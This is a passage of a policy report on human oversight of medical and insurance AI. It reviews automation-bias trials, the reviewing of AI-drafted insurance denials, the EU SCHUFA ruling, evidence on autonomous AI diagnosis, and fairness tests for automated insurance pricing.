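Trials with language models have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 while others used ordinary reference tools. According to Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the 50 doctors' median scores were 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance, but GPT-4 alone scored much higher. In a later trial, doctors using GPT-4 did better on patient care tasks but took longer,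 according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening. Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the usual method. According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, without raising more false alarms. Their reading workload fell by 44 percent. The radiologists could look at the image themselves, which is easier than checking a long written argument for a diagnosis.

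Doctors can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, even though both might rest on the same shadow in the image. In a 2023 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

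### What happens when the AI is wrong

Average scores do not show how often people catch the AI's mistakes. Several researchers have measured this by giving doctors wrong advice on purpose. They were looking for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

In an older experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. Real products are wrong less often, and no patient's health depended on the answers, so the drop in practice could be larger or smaller.

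Training does not reliably prevent doctors from following an AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Because that gap is an average over all six cases, it would be about 28 points on the three cases with planted errors if both groups did equally well on the other three.

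References can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions, looked at an AI's answers with their sources, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Whether the doctors resisted bad advice depended mostly on the citations. When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is large. A denial that cites a paragraph of the plan's medical policy might persuade a reviewer in the same way, even if the paragraph doesn't fit the patient.

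Automation bias accounts for only some of the errors that reviewers miss. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI gave pathologists a wrong diagnosis in 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of the 120 (22 percent) and agreed with the AI in 93. But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist had already made a wrong diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. In the other 12, the pathologist changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing it. Most of these cases were probably hard for both the pathologists and the AI, and telling pathologists to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

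People also defer to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same bad advice hurt doctors' accuracy about as much whether researchers said it came from an AI or a human expert. A second physician who sees the first physician's decision before reading the file might therefore miss the same error.

All of these participants diagnosed patients or answered medical questions; none reviewed insurance requests. An insurer's reviewer may see hundreds of correct denials before a wrong one, while the doctors in Pakistan saw errors in half of their cases. Rare errors are generally easier to miss, so a health plan's reviewer could do worse than these doctors. But checking whether a file contains a physical therapy record is easier than diagnosing a rare disease.

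### Time, information, authority and skill

A reviewer who resists automation bias can still miss errors for other reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Time pressure is most obvious in Cigna's case. According to ProPublica, the company gave more than 70 of its doctors a spreadsheet that let them compare how many cases each had handled, and one manager called it the "productivity dashboard". Three former medical directors said it showed that Cigna valued speed. In an experiment with pathology images, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7 percent of cases. Time pressure seemed to pull people closer to the AI's wrong answers. It did not make the bias more frequent, though the small number of cases may have hidden such an effect.

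Even a reviewer who takes time can miss errors when information is missing. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims they received for denial lacked basic facts such as the patient's gender. A physician who sees only the software's summary might not know, for example, that Kolb's doctor suspected a fracture. Mello and colleagues worry that AI summaries give reviewers "preconceived notions" of the right answer.

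Reviewers may also stop looking for what the AI leaves out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI failed to mark was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. A health plan's reviewer might similarly skip a doctor's note that the software's summary omitted.

Experiments reveal little about reviewers' authority to overrule the AI, because participants were free to disagree with it. Employees may not have that freedom, as the patients in the nH Predict lawsuit allege. Mello and colleagues also report concern that insurers pressure reviewers to follow AI recommendations closely. If a reviewer expects to lose her bonus for disagreeing with the AI, more time or a fuller file would not help.

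Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to check the AI. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez summarizes, examined colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When working without AI, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures in the three months before the centers introduced it, and in 22.4 percent of 648 procedures in the three months after.

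That is about a fifth fewer, but the study was not randomized. The doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the second period, and three months is too short to show whether the loss lasts. AI also helps doctors while they are using it. In a separate randomized trial with 685 patients, it raised the share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma from 40 to 55 percent. Loss of skill matters most when the AI fails or when a law relies on the doctor as an independent check. A physician who has spent five years approving denials drafted by AI might be worse at judging a request from scratch, though the colonoscopy study is only weak evidence for that.

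### Reviewing 10,000 denials

Suppose a health plan's software proposes 10,000 denials a year and 5 percent of them, or 500, are wrong. Physicians review each proposed denial for ten minutes and never overturn a correct one. The table compares physicians who catch 20 percent of the errors with physicians who catch 80 percent.

| | Reviewers catch 20% of errors | Reviewers catch 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
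| Wrongful denials corrected | 100 | 400 |
| Wrongful denials that reach patients | 400 | 100 |
| Share of all proposed denials overturned | 1% | 4% |
| Total review time | 1,667 hours | 1,667 hours |
| Review time per corrected denial | 16.7 hours | 4.2 hours |

If a physician's time costs $200 an hour, either review costs about $333,000 a year, or about $3,300 per correction by the weaker reviewers and $830 per correction by the stronger ones. These amounts might be worth paying for a cancer scan but not for a $30 blood test. At 1.2 seconds a case, the review would take three hours and twenty minutes.

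The 20 percent figure is close to the results for inexperienced radiologists and for the lung pathologists when the AI was wrong. The 80 percent figure is higher than the result for even the very experienced radiologists. But the dermatology doctors who already had the right answer resisted wrong advice 92 percent of the time when its citations did not support it, so a high rate may be possible when errors are easy to see.

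Cutting the software's error rate from 5 to 4 percent would prevent as many wrongful denials as the weaker reviewers do, without any review time. Matching the stronger reviewers would require cutting the rate to 1 percent. This supports testing the software over reviewing its decisions when reviewers are poor, but a plan with good reviewers would issue many more wrongful denials if it dropped them.

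### Making review work

Green suggested having reviewers record a preliminary decision before they see the software's answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested both orders with 70 US doctors and a customized version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups beat the 75 percent that doctors scored with ordinary resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher.

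Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, so their trial mostly measured how well doctors use good advice. The doctors in the dermatology study also answered before seeing the AI's advice, and they still abandoned correct answers when its citations looked convincing. Judging first therefore does not seem to be enough, but it leaves a record of the reviewer's independent judgment, which an auditor could compare with her final decision. It also uses up much of the time the software was meant to save.

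Warnings may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of how reliable its advice was likely to be in each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1 to 14 points. Three other AI models supplied these ratings, so part of the improvement came from other software checking ChatGPT's advice. An insurer could use the same method to send doubtful denials to its most experienced physicians.

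Planted errors can also measure how well reviewers perform in everyday work. Airports have long tested baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays. A health plan could put 50 wrong denials into a physician's queue and stop them before they reached a patient. If she caught 10, her true detection rate would probably be between 11 and 33 percent, which is precise enough to show that her review is a weak safeguard. The planted cases would have to resemble real mistakes, including summaries that leave out an important note.

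A minimum review time is easier to enforce but is a weaker measure of quality. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial spent 10 to 12 minutes on each complicated case, so a ten-minute minimum would not be excessive for such cases. But a physician can leave a file open while she answers email, and ten minutes is too long for a duplicate bill. A low minimum, such as one minute for any denial based on medical necessity, would at least prevent physicians from signing 50 denials at a time.

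States could also make insurers publish how often reviewers overturn the software's decisions, but that rate is hard to interpret by itself. In the example above, a 1 percent overturn rate meant that reviewers missed 400 of 500 errors. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of errors would produce the same rate if the software were wrong only 1.25 percent of the time. A regulator who also had the results for planted errors could tell the two cases apart. If insurers had to publish only the overturn rate, they might be tempted to raise it by having their software propose some obviously bad denials for reviewers to reject.

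### The SCHUFA ruling

Whether a law applies can also depend on how much the software influenced the result, even if a person signed off on it. The European Union's highest court took this approach in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

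EU data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, an applicant could be unable to get an explanation from either company, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA claimed that it had not made a decision.

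The ruling does not ban credit scores. EU law allows automated decisions in some circumstances, such as when a national law authorizes them with suitable safeguards. The person affected can often demand human intervention, but would still need a reviewer who can catch a mistake.

Under a sole-basis rule like Nebraska's, Kolb's health plan could defend itself by showing that a physician agreed with the software. EU law does not apply to the plan, but similar reasoning would weaken that defense. If the plan's physicians accepted 99 percent of the software's recommendations, Kolb could argue that the recommendation was the real decision. The plan could answer that its physicians agreed so often because the software was nearly always right. The court did not say what percentage would count as drawing "strongly" on a score, so a judge would need other evidence to choose between those explanations,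 such as how the same physicians handled planted errors.

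## Is AI accurate enough to diagnose and treat without a clinician?

Removing a weak human reviewer is safe only if the AI performs well enough alone. On written medical cases, AI now diagnoses far more accurately than general physicians. We have much less evidence about what happens to real patients when nobody checks the AI.

Researchers test medical AI in three main ways. They give it written cases with known answers, run it on the records of past patients, or use it in the care of new patients. In any of these tests, the AI may work alone or advise a clinician. If patients do well when the AI advises a clinician, the clinician may have caught the AI's mistakes, so the trial can't show that patients would do as well without the clinician.

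### Written test cases

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, uses a language model to play a panel of five doctors, including one who ranks the likely diseases, one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who monitors the cost. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A second program answers the questions using the full case file, and a third grades the diagnosis.

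In that first version of the study, MAI-DxO working alone diagnosed up to 85.5 percent of the cases correctly, while experienced physicians averaged 20 percent. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy objected in *AI vs doctors* (2025) that the study included only 21 physicians, who could not use textbooks or consult colleagues. Microsoft published a newer version in *Science* in October 2026, in which doctors could look things up. MAI-DxO scored 83.2 percent and the doctors 36.1 percent, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026).

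Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors were generalists, not specialists working together. A family doctor who could not explain a patient's symptoms would normally refer her to someone else, so the 36 percent figure does not measure the accuracy of the whole health system. It may be closer to the accuracy a patient gets in a town with no specialists.

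The simulation also makes the patient unusually easy to question. The program playing the patient has every fact in the file and answers in clinical language. If the AI orders a test that the published case never mentioned, the program generates a plausible result. Physicians who checked 508 of its answers found only eight potential problems and no answer that gave away the diagnosis, so it seems to work as intended. But in real care, a patient may forget a symptom or a lab may lose a sample.

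Every patient in these cases also had an illness notable enough for a medical journal to publish. The test therefore measures how well AI finds a disease when there is one, but not how often it would alarm someone like Kolb, whose back pain most likely comes from a strained muscle.

### Past patient records

Ordinary hospital records cover more typical patients and contain messier notes. Microsoft's newer study also converted 325 emergency department admission records into the same question-and-answer exercise. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 80.3 percent of the cases, compared with 46.8 percent for generalist physicians, according to ICT&health. If all of those patients were admitted, as the description suggests, the test left out patients whom doctors sent home, for whom a missed emergency is especially dangerous.

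Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model on the records of Beth Israel emergency department patients. They graded its diagnoses at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission. Working alone, the model matched or often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The model was o1-preview, according to Angelo's *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (2026). OpenAI released it in 2024, and current models would probably do better.

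The AI in such a study still depends on people, because a nurse or doctor has already questioned and examined the patient and decided what to write down. Its advice also has no effect on the patient's care. If the AI would have sent home a patient whom the doctors admitted and treated, her record shows that she recovered in the hospital, but not whether she would have recovered at home.

### An AI that interviews patients

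*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's chatbot AMIE on one part of a doctor's job, talking with patients about their symptoms. One hundred patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. AMIE asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it, and the patient then saw a clinician as planned. The study had no comparison group of patients who did not use AMIE.

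The physicians never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, but they spoke up three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct a date. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent of conversations needing to be stopped. Google switched to a faster model after 50 conversations, so each version was tested with only about 50 patients, and the upper limit for each is about 6 percent.

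AMIE's first choice matched the final diagnosis for 56 percent of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. The final diagnosis was among its top three choices for 75 percent of patients and on its full list of up to seven for 90 percent. The 56 percent figure is hard to interpret because no test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the cases. Some of AMIE's apparent errors may have been disagreements with a clinician's best guess about an illness that went away by itself.

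Physicians who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as good and as safe as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the clinicians could examine the patient and had received AMIE's transcript.

A list of seven possible diagnoses is useful to a doctor who can examine the patient and order a test, but an AI working alone would have to choose one and act on it.

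Google has since run a randomized study comparing an ordinary chatbot with AI agents that prepare patients for a medical visit (*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, 2026). Because the patients are preparing to see a clinician, even an excellent result would not show that they could skip the visit.

### Trials of AI as an adviser

A much larger trial in Kenya tested AI as an adviser. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see patients without a doctor. Its program, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red light, which the officer can ignore.

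In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the AI system and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI. The plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

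Treatment rarely fails in primary care, which makes any improvement hard to detect. A trial would need about 139,000 people, co-author Bilal Mateen said in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

Mistakes are more common and easier to count. In an earlier study of 39,849 visits, Penda's clinicians made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with the program, according to OpenAI, which worked with Penda. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) estimated that the program would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 Penda visits a year. Reviewers in the randomized trial also judged the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans better. Many of the prevented errors might not have affected the patient, since a child with a cold usually recovers even if the notes contain the wrong diagnosis. *A primer on evaluation methods for large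 language models in healthcare* (2026) describes this as a general problem. Deaths matter more than errors, but researchers can't trace a change in deaths to the AI as easily because deaths have many other causes.

The Kenyan trial also gives some idea of what the officers contributed. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the program had shown a red light and rated its advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. An officer could reject that advice, but no one could have done so if the AI had acted alone.

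On the other hand, the experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. The experts had rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned good advice, which the officers had presumably ignored or only partly followed. A system that acted by itself might have helped some of those patients and harmed others.

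Breast cancer screening provides stronger evidence that AI can replace some human work. In the Swedish trial, AI support helped radiologists find more cancers with less work. The program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also highlighted suspicious areas, according to The ASCO Post.

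The final results, published in January 2026, cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with the usual two radiologists, according to HealthDay (2026). That is 12 percent fewer, or about 11 fewer cancers among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group, but the difference could be chance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) describes the trial as a non-inferiority trial, meaning it was designed to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were advanced or aggressive, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

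The Swedish trial is good evidence for replacing one of two radiologists with AI on most scans, but it provides no evidence for replacing both, because a radiologist read every scan.

AI has also helped emergency nurses decide which patients need care first. Xi's *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarizes a study in which nurses used an AI tool but still made the decisions themselves. With the tool, they more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

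To find out whether a clinician is necessary, researchers could randomly assign patients to a clinician, a clinician with AI, or AI alone with a way to reach a clinician in an emergency. None of the trials above included a group diagnosed and treated by AI alone. The review *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that language models are not yet safe for autonomous clinical decision support, and the trials above don't refute that.

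Narrower software is closer to working without a clinician. IDx-DR already checks for an eye disease without a clinician's interpretation, but it can detect only that disease, and only in one kind of photograph. Utah's prescribing pilots are also narrow and have handled few patients so far.

### Where AI is likely to fail

An AI that reasons well can still go wrong if it starts with the wrong facts. Two of the 114 people who began a conversation with AMIE turned out to have a different problem from the one in their chart, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. Brodeur and colleagues had excluded both kinds of problem, so the patients left the study. An embarrassed patient might not correct the record. Suppose Kolb tells a chatbot about her back pain but not about her new trouble urinating, because she doesn't think the two are related. Together, the two symptoms can be signs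 of a compressed nerve that needs surgery within a day or two. A good chatbot would ask about urinary problems, but Kolb would still have to answer accurately.

Some facts also require an examination. NPR describes a four-month-old boy in Nairobi who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult flagged his high heart rate and prompted the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh, and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it without the prompt. But someone had to measure the boy's heart rate before the program could flag it, and the program would not have detected the whoosh.

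Brodeur and colleagues cite emerging evidence that language models can underestimate how urgent a problem is, and that patients can't always tell adequate medical advice from inadequate. Patients can still benefit from using AI by themselves. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study of a symptom checker that made patients less uncertain and led them to use health care more appropriately. The program helped them decide where to seek care, which is a more modest task than treating them.

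Rare emergencies are hard to study because researchers usually keep them out of trials. Clinic staff had already determined that AMIE's patients did not need emergency care, and the Kenyan trial excluded people who needed immediate stabilization. Some emergencies look ordinary at first, so a few could still enter a trial. But if 1 in 500 people with back pain had a dangerous condition, a study of 100 such people would have only an 18 percent chance of including at least one.

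AI may also do worse with patients unlike those in its training data or trials. Agweyu and colleagues warn that language models learn mostly from wealthy countries' health systems and may be poorly suited to clinics elsewhere. American regulators face the reverse problem, since a result from private clinics in Nairobi may not hold in rural Utah. Patients in the AMIE study had to speak English as their primary language, have an account on the clinic's website and use a device other than a cell phone. They were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. People who speak little English or own only a phone often have the most trouble getting care, so the study excluded some of the people an AI doctor is supposed to help.

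Some AI systems err by ordering too much care. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) found that, across 200 cases, language models recommended tests and referrals that cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians chose. Excessive ordering may be easier to fix than missed diagnoses. In Microsoft's 2025 study, workups by OpenAI's o3 model cost $7,850 per case by itself and $2,397 as part of the MAI-DxO system, with about the same accuracy. Physicians' workups cost $2,963.

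### A patient with a doctor and a patient without one

Whether AI is accurate enough depends on what the patient would get instead. Suppose Kolb and her cousin Ray both develop a fever and severe back pain. Kolb's doctor can see her tomorrow. Ray has no insurance and lives three hours from a clinic, so he would see nobody unless he got much worse.

The table follows 1,000 people with these symptoms, 20 of whom have a dangerous infection. All of the numbers are invented.

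| Who assesses the 1,000 patients | Infections caught in time | Patients harmed by wrong treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor | 18 | 2 |
| AI alone | 16 | 5 |
| Nobody | 4 | 0 |

If AI replaced the doctor for patients like Kolb, it would miss infections in two more people, and three more would suffer from wrong treatment. A law requiring a doctor would protect them. For patients like Ray, AI would catch 12 more infections but harm five people, so the same law would probably do more harm than good. The general argument from delay is much stronger for patients like Ray.

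The result for Ray depends on how serious the harms are and how well the AI works with people like him. If the wrong treatments caused only rashes, AI would clearly be worth having. If each wrong treatment were more than 2.4 times as bad as a missed infection, AI would do more harm than good even for people with no alternative. If patients described their symptoms so poorly that the AI caught only nine infections, it would help five patients and harm five.

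AI could also become better than the doctor. If it caught 19 infections and harmed one person, Kolb would be safer if the AI decided instead of her doctor, and a law that required the doctor to decide would cause deaths. Microsoft's results make this plausible for diagnosis from written information, but they do not show it for a whole visit, in which somebody has to collect the information and treat the patient.

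A plain accuracy score hides some of these differences, because a missed cold and a missed heart attack each count as one error. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark for medical AI, gives more weight to severe errors when it scores management plans. A state considering whether to approve an AI for use without a clinician would learn more from such a score, especially if the developer also reported the most severe errors separately.

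### The chance to correct a mistake

An error does less damage if someone notices it in time to correct it. If an AI recommends the wrong acne cream, the patient can see that it isn't working and try another. A wrong dose of a blood pressure drug is more dangerous, but a home monitor may reveal the problem within days. If an AI mistakes a heart attack for heartburn, the patient may have only hours to get treatment. The AI would therefore need to be much more accurate about chest pain than about acne before a state let it act alone.

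Access to care also affects how dangerous an AI's mistake is. If an AI wrongly told Kolb that she had strained a muscle, her doctor might discover the infection at her next appointment. Ray has no appointment at which a doctor could catch the mistake. If he got worse, the AI's reassurance could persuade him to wait when he might otherwise have gone to a hospital. He has the most to gain from an accurate AI, but he is also the least protected from its errors. A state could reduce his risk by requiring the AI to check on him the next day, list the symptoms that mean he should go to a hospital, and connect him to a clinician by phone if his answers were worrying.

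A patient who has to wait six weeks for an appointment could get an answer from an AI today and have a doctor check it later. This works well for a rash or poor sleep, but a cancer or an infection might get worse before the doctor checks.

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu and colleagues. The case for letting AI act alone is stronger where a clinical officer sees five or six patients an hour with no specialist to call. But even there, access is only part of the problem, because 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. These patients might benefit more from an AI that advised their clinician than from one that replaced the clinician.

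Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor and researcher who was not involved in the Kenyan trial, told NPR that AI's biggest impact may be on timely access to care. AI could deal with patients directly, or draft a health worker's notes so that she could see more patients. The trial did not measure either effect.

Allowing AI to treat patients like Ray without a clinician could put more patients in his position. If a rural clinic replaced its only nurse practitioner with an AI, its patients would lose the person who could correct the AI's mistakes. States could watch for this by asking patients in a pilot what they would have done without the AI. Utah's pilot is giving people care they lacked if most of Doctronic's patients would otherwise have run out of medicine. But if most would have called their regular doctor, the AI should have to do at least as well as that doctor.

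## Does automated pricing treat people unfairly, and can oversight detect it?

Unlike a wrong diagnosis, which affects one patient, an unfair pricing formula can affect a whole group, even when the software calculates every quote correctly. A formula can charge one racial group more without using data on race if it raises prices for traits that are more common in that group, such as a poor credit history or an address in a certain ZIP code.

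### An example with two groups

Suppose an insurer charges a base premium of $600 and adds 30 percent for drivers with a flag, such as a low credit score. The flag applies to 20 percent of drivers in group A and 50 percent in group B. Drivers with the flag pay $780, so premiums average $636 in group A and $690 in group B.

Whether the $54 gap is unfair depends on how much flagged drivers cost to insure and on which test a regulator applies.

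| Flagged drivers' claims cost | Actuarial test (prices match expected costs) | Disparate impact test (group averages) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% more | Passes | $54 gap, all of it explained by claims |
| 10% more | Fails | $54 gap, of which claims explain $18 |
| No more | Fails | $54 gap, none of it explained by claims |

The two tests reflect different ideas of fairness. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) distinguishes individual fairness (treating similar policyholders similarly) from group fairness (equitable outcomes across demographic groups). If flagged drivers actually cost 30 percent more to insure, an insurer cannot both match prices to each driver's expected costs and charge the two groups the same average price. Colorado and New York avoid this conflict by allowing gaps that an insurer can justify.

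An employee looking at a single $780 quote can confirm that the driver has the flag and that the software added 30 percent. She can't tell whether flagged drivers file more claims or which group has more flagged drivers. To find out, she would need claims and group data on thousands of customers. Telling her that the model may be biased might not help either. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) cites a study in which people who labeled emotions were swayed by software's biased scores even after learning about its fairness problems.

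A variable can also predict claims only because it stands in for group membership. Suppose group B's drivers have lower credit scores on average and live near more dangerous roads, but credit scores have nothing to do with accidents within either group. An insurer whose model leaves out both group membership and the roads would charge more for low credit, because drivers with low credit are more likely to belong to group B. This is called proxy discrimination. Researchers can test for it by fitting a statistical model with and without group membership. If adding group membership weakens the variable's effect, the variable was partly a proxy.

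### The federal study of credit scores

Credit scores are the classic case. In 2003, Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to study how insurers' use of credit histories affects different groups. The FTC obtained data on 2000 and 2001 policies from five car insurers with 27 percent of the market, according to the trade publication insideARM.

The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) concluded that the scores predict both the number of claims and their total cost. Adding the scores to a model of risk changed the average predicted cost of claims for each group:

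| Group | Change in predicted cost |
|---|---|
| African Americans | +10% |
| Hispanics | +4.2% |
| Non-Hispanic whites | −1.6% |
| Asians | −4.9% |

The FTC then repeated the calculation with controls for race, ethnicity and neighborhood income. The increases fell slightly, to 8.9 percent for African Americans and 3.5 percent for Hispanics. Proxy effects therefore accounted for about a ninth of the increase for African Americans and a sixth for Hispanics. Scores also predicted claims within each minority group, so they were not only a stand-in for race. In this data, credit scores mostly resembled the first row of the example table, where prices match claims but one group still pays more.

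The FTC could not determine why credit history predicts car insurance claims. It also tried several ways to build a score that predicted claims well with smaller racial gaps, but none worked. An insurer could cite this result when New York's regulator asks whether a less discriminatory method exists. The FTC acknowledged, however, that such a score might still be possible, and insurers now have data they lacked in 2001, including records of how people drive.

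One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented because she distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set", which the insurers had supplied.

### Quotes in Illinois neighborhoods

*How Zip Codes Impact Maryland Auto Insurance Premiums*, an advocacy brief, compares prices from ten large insurers by neighborhood. It reports that people of color consistently pay more, even when the comparison assumes a clean driving record. A price gap alone does not show whether claims also cost more in the neighborhoods with higher prices.

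Huang and Hooker included insurance claims when they analyzed quotes from 2017 that ProPublica had gathered from 34 Illinois car insurers in 923 ZIP codes. The quotes were all for an imaginary 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry, and only her address varied.

Quotes averaged $482 a year in the 104 ZIP codes where at least half of the residents were not white, and $356 elsewhere. Quotes in those ZIP codes were 35.5 percent higher, but claims there cost only 11.6 percent more. After adjusting for the cost of claims and for whether the address was in Chicago, Huang and Hooker found a gap at every insurer, from $34 to $158 a year.

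Huang and Hooker also reversed the usual burden of proof. In an ordinary statistical test, an insurer passes unless the data show a gap, so an unfair insurer can pass because the sample is too small. They would pass an insurer only if the data showed that its gap was less than 5 percent of the average premium, or $18.51, and that the ratio between the groups' prices was within a set limit. If the sample were too small to tell, the result would be "insufficient information." All 34 insurers failed this test.

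Huang and Hooker then checked whether the insurers' response to local claims costs was partly a proxy for race. The usual formula flagged none of the 34 companies, but Huang and Hooker argue that it doesn't work for pricing software because it treats the models with and without race as if they came from independent samples, when both use the same quotes. Errors shared by both models cancel out when the two are compared, just as a scale that is off by two pounds can still accurately measure the weight of your shoes if you weigh yourself with and without them.

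Correcting the formula reduced the statistical uncertainty by an average of 92 percent and made the proxy effect significant for all 34 insurers. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 insurers for which adding race changed the effect of claims costs by more than 10 percent. They chose that threshold themselves, and it led them to flag one GEICO company at 10.2 percent but not Metropolitan Group Property and Casualty at 9.3 percent.

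The insurance industry disputed ProPublica's original analysis, arguing that average claims across all insurers are a poor measure of any one company's risks. The claims data were also from 2012 to 2014, several years before the quotes, and Huang and Hooker could adjust for only two factors, so some of the gap may have a legitimate explanation. Huang and Hooker present the results to illustrate their method, not to judge any company. A regulator could run a better test because it can demand each insurer's own claims records.

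### Premiums and claims in Washington, D.C.

The District of Columbia's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) first examined several insurers' pricing models and found that they worked as intended and contained nothing that would directly introduce bias. That review could not show whether the models were unintentionally biased, so DISB then collected data on what customers paid.

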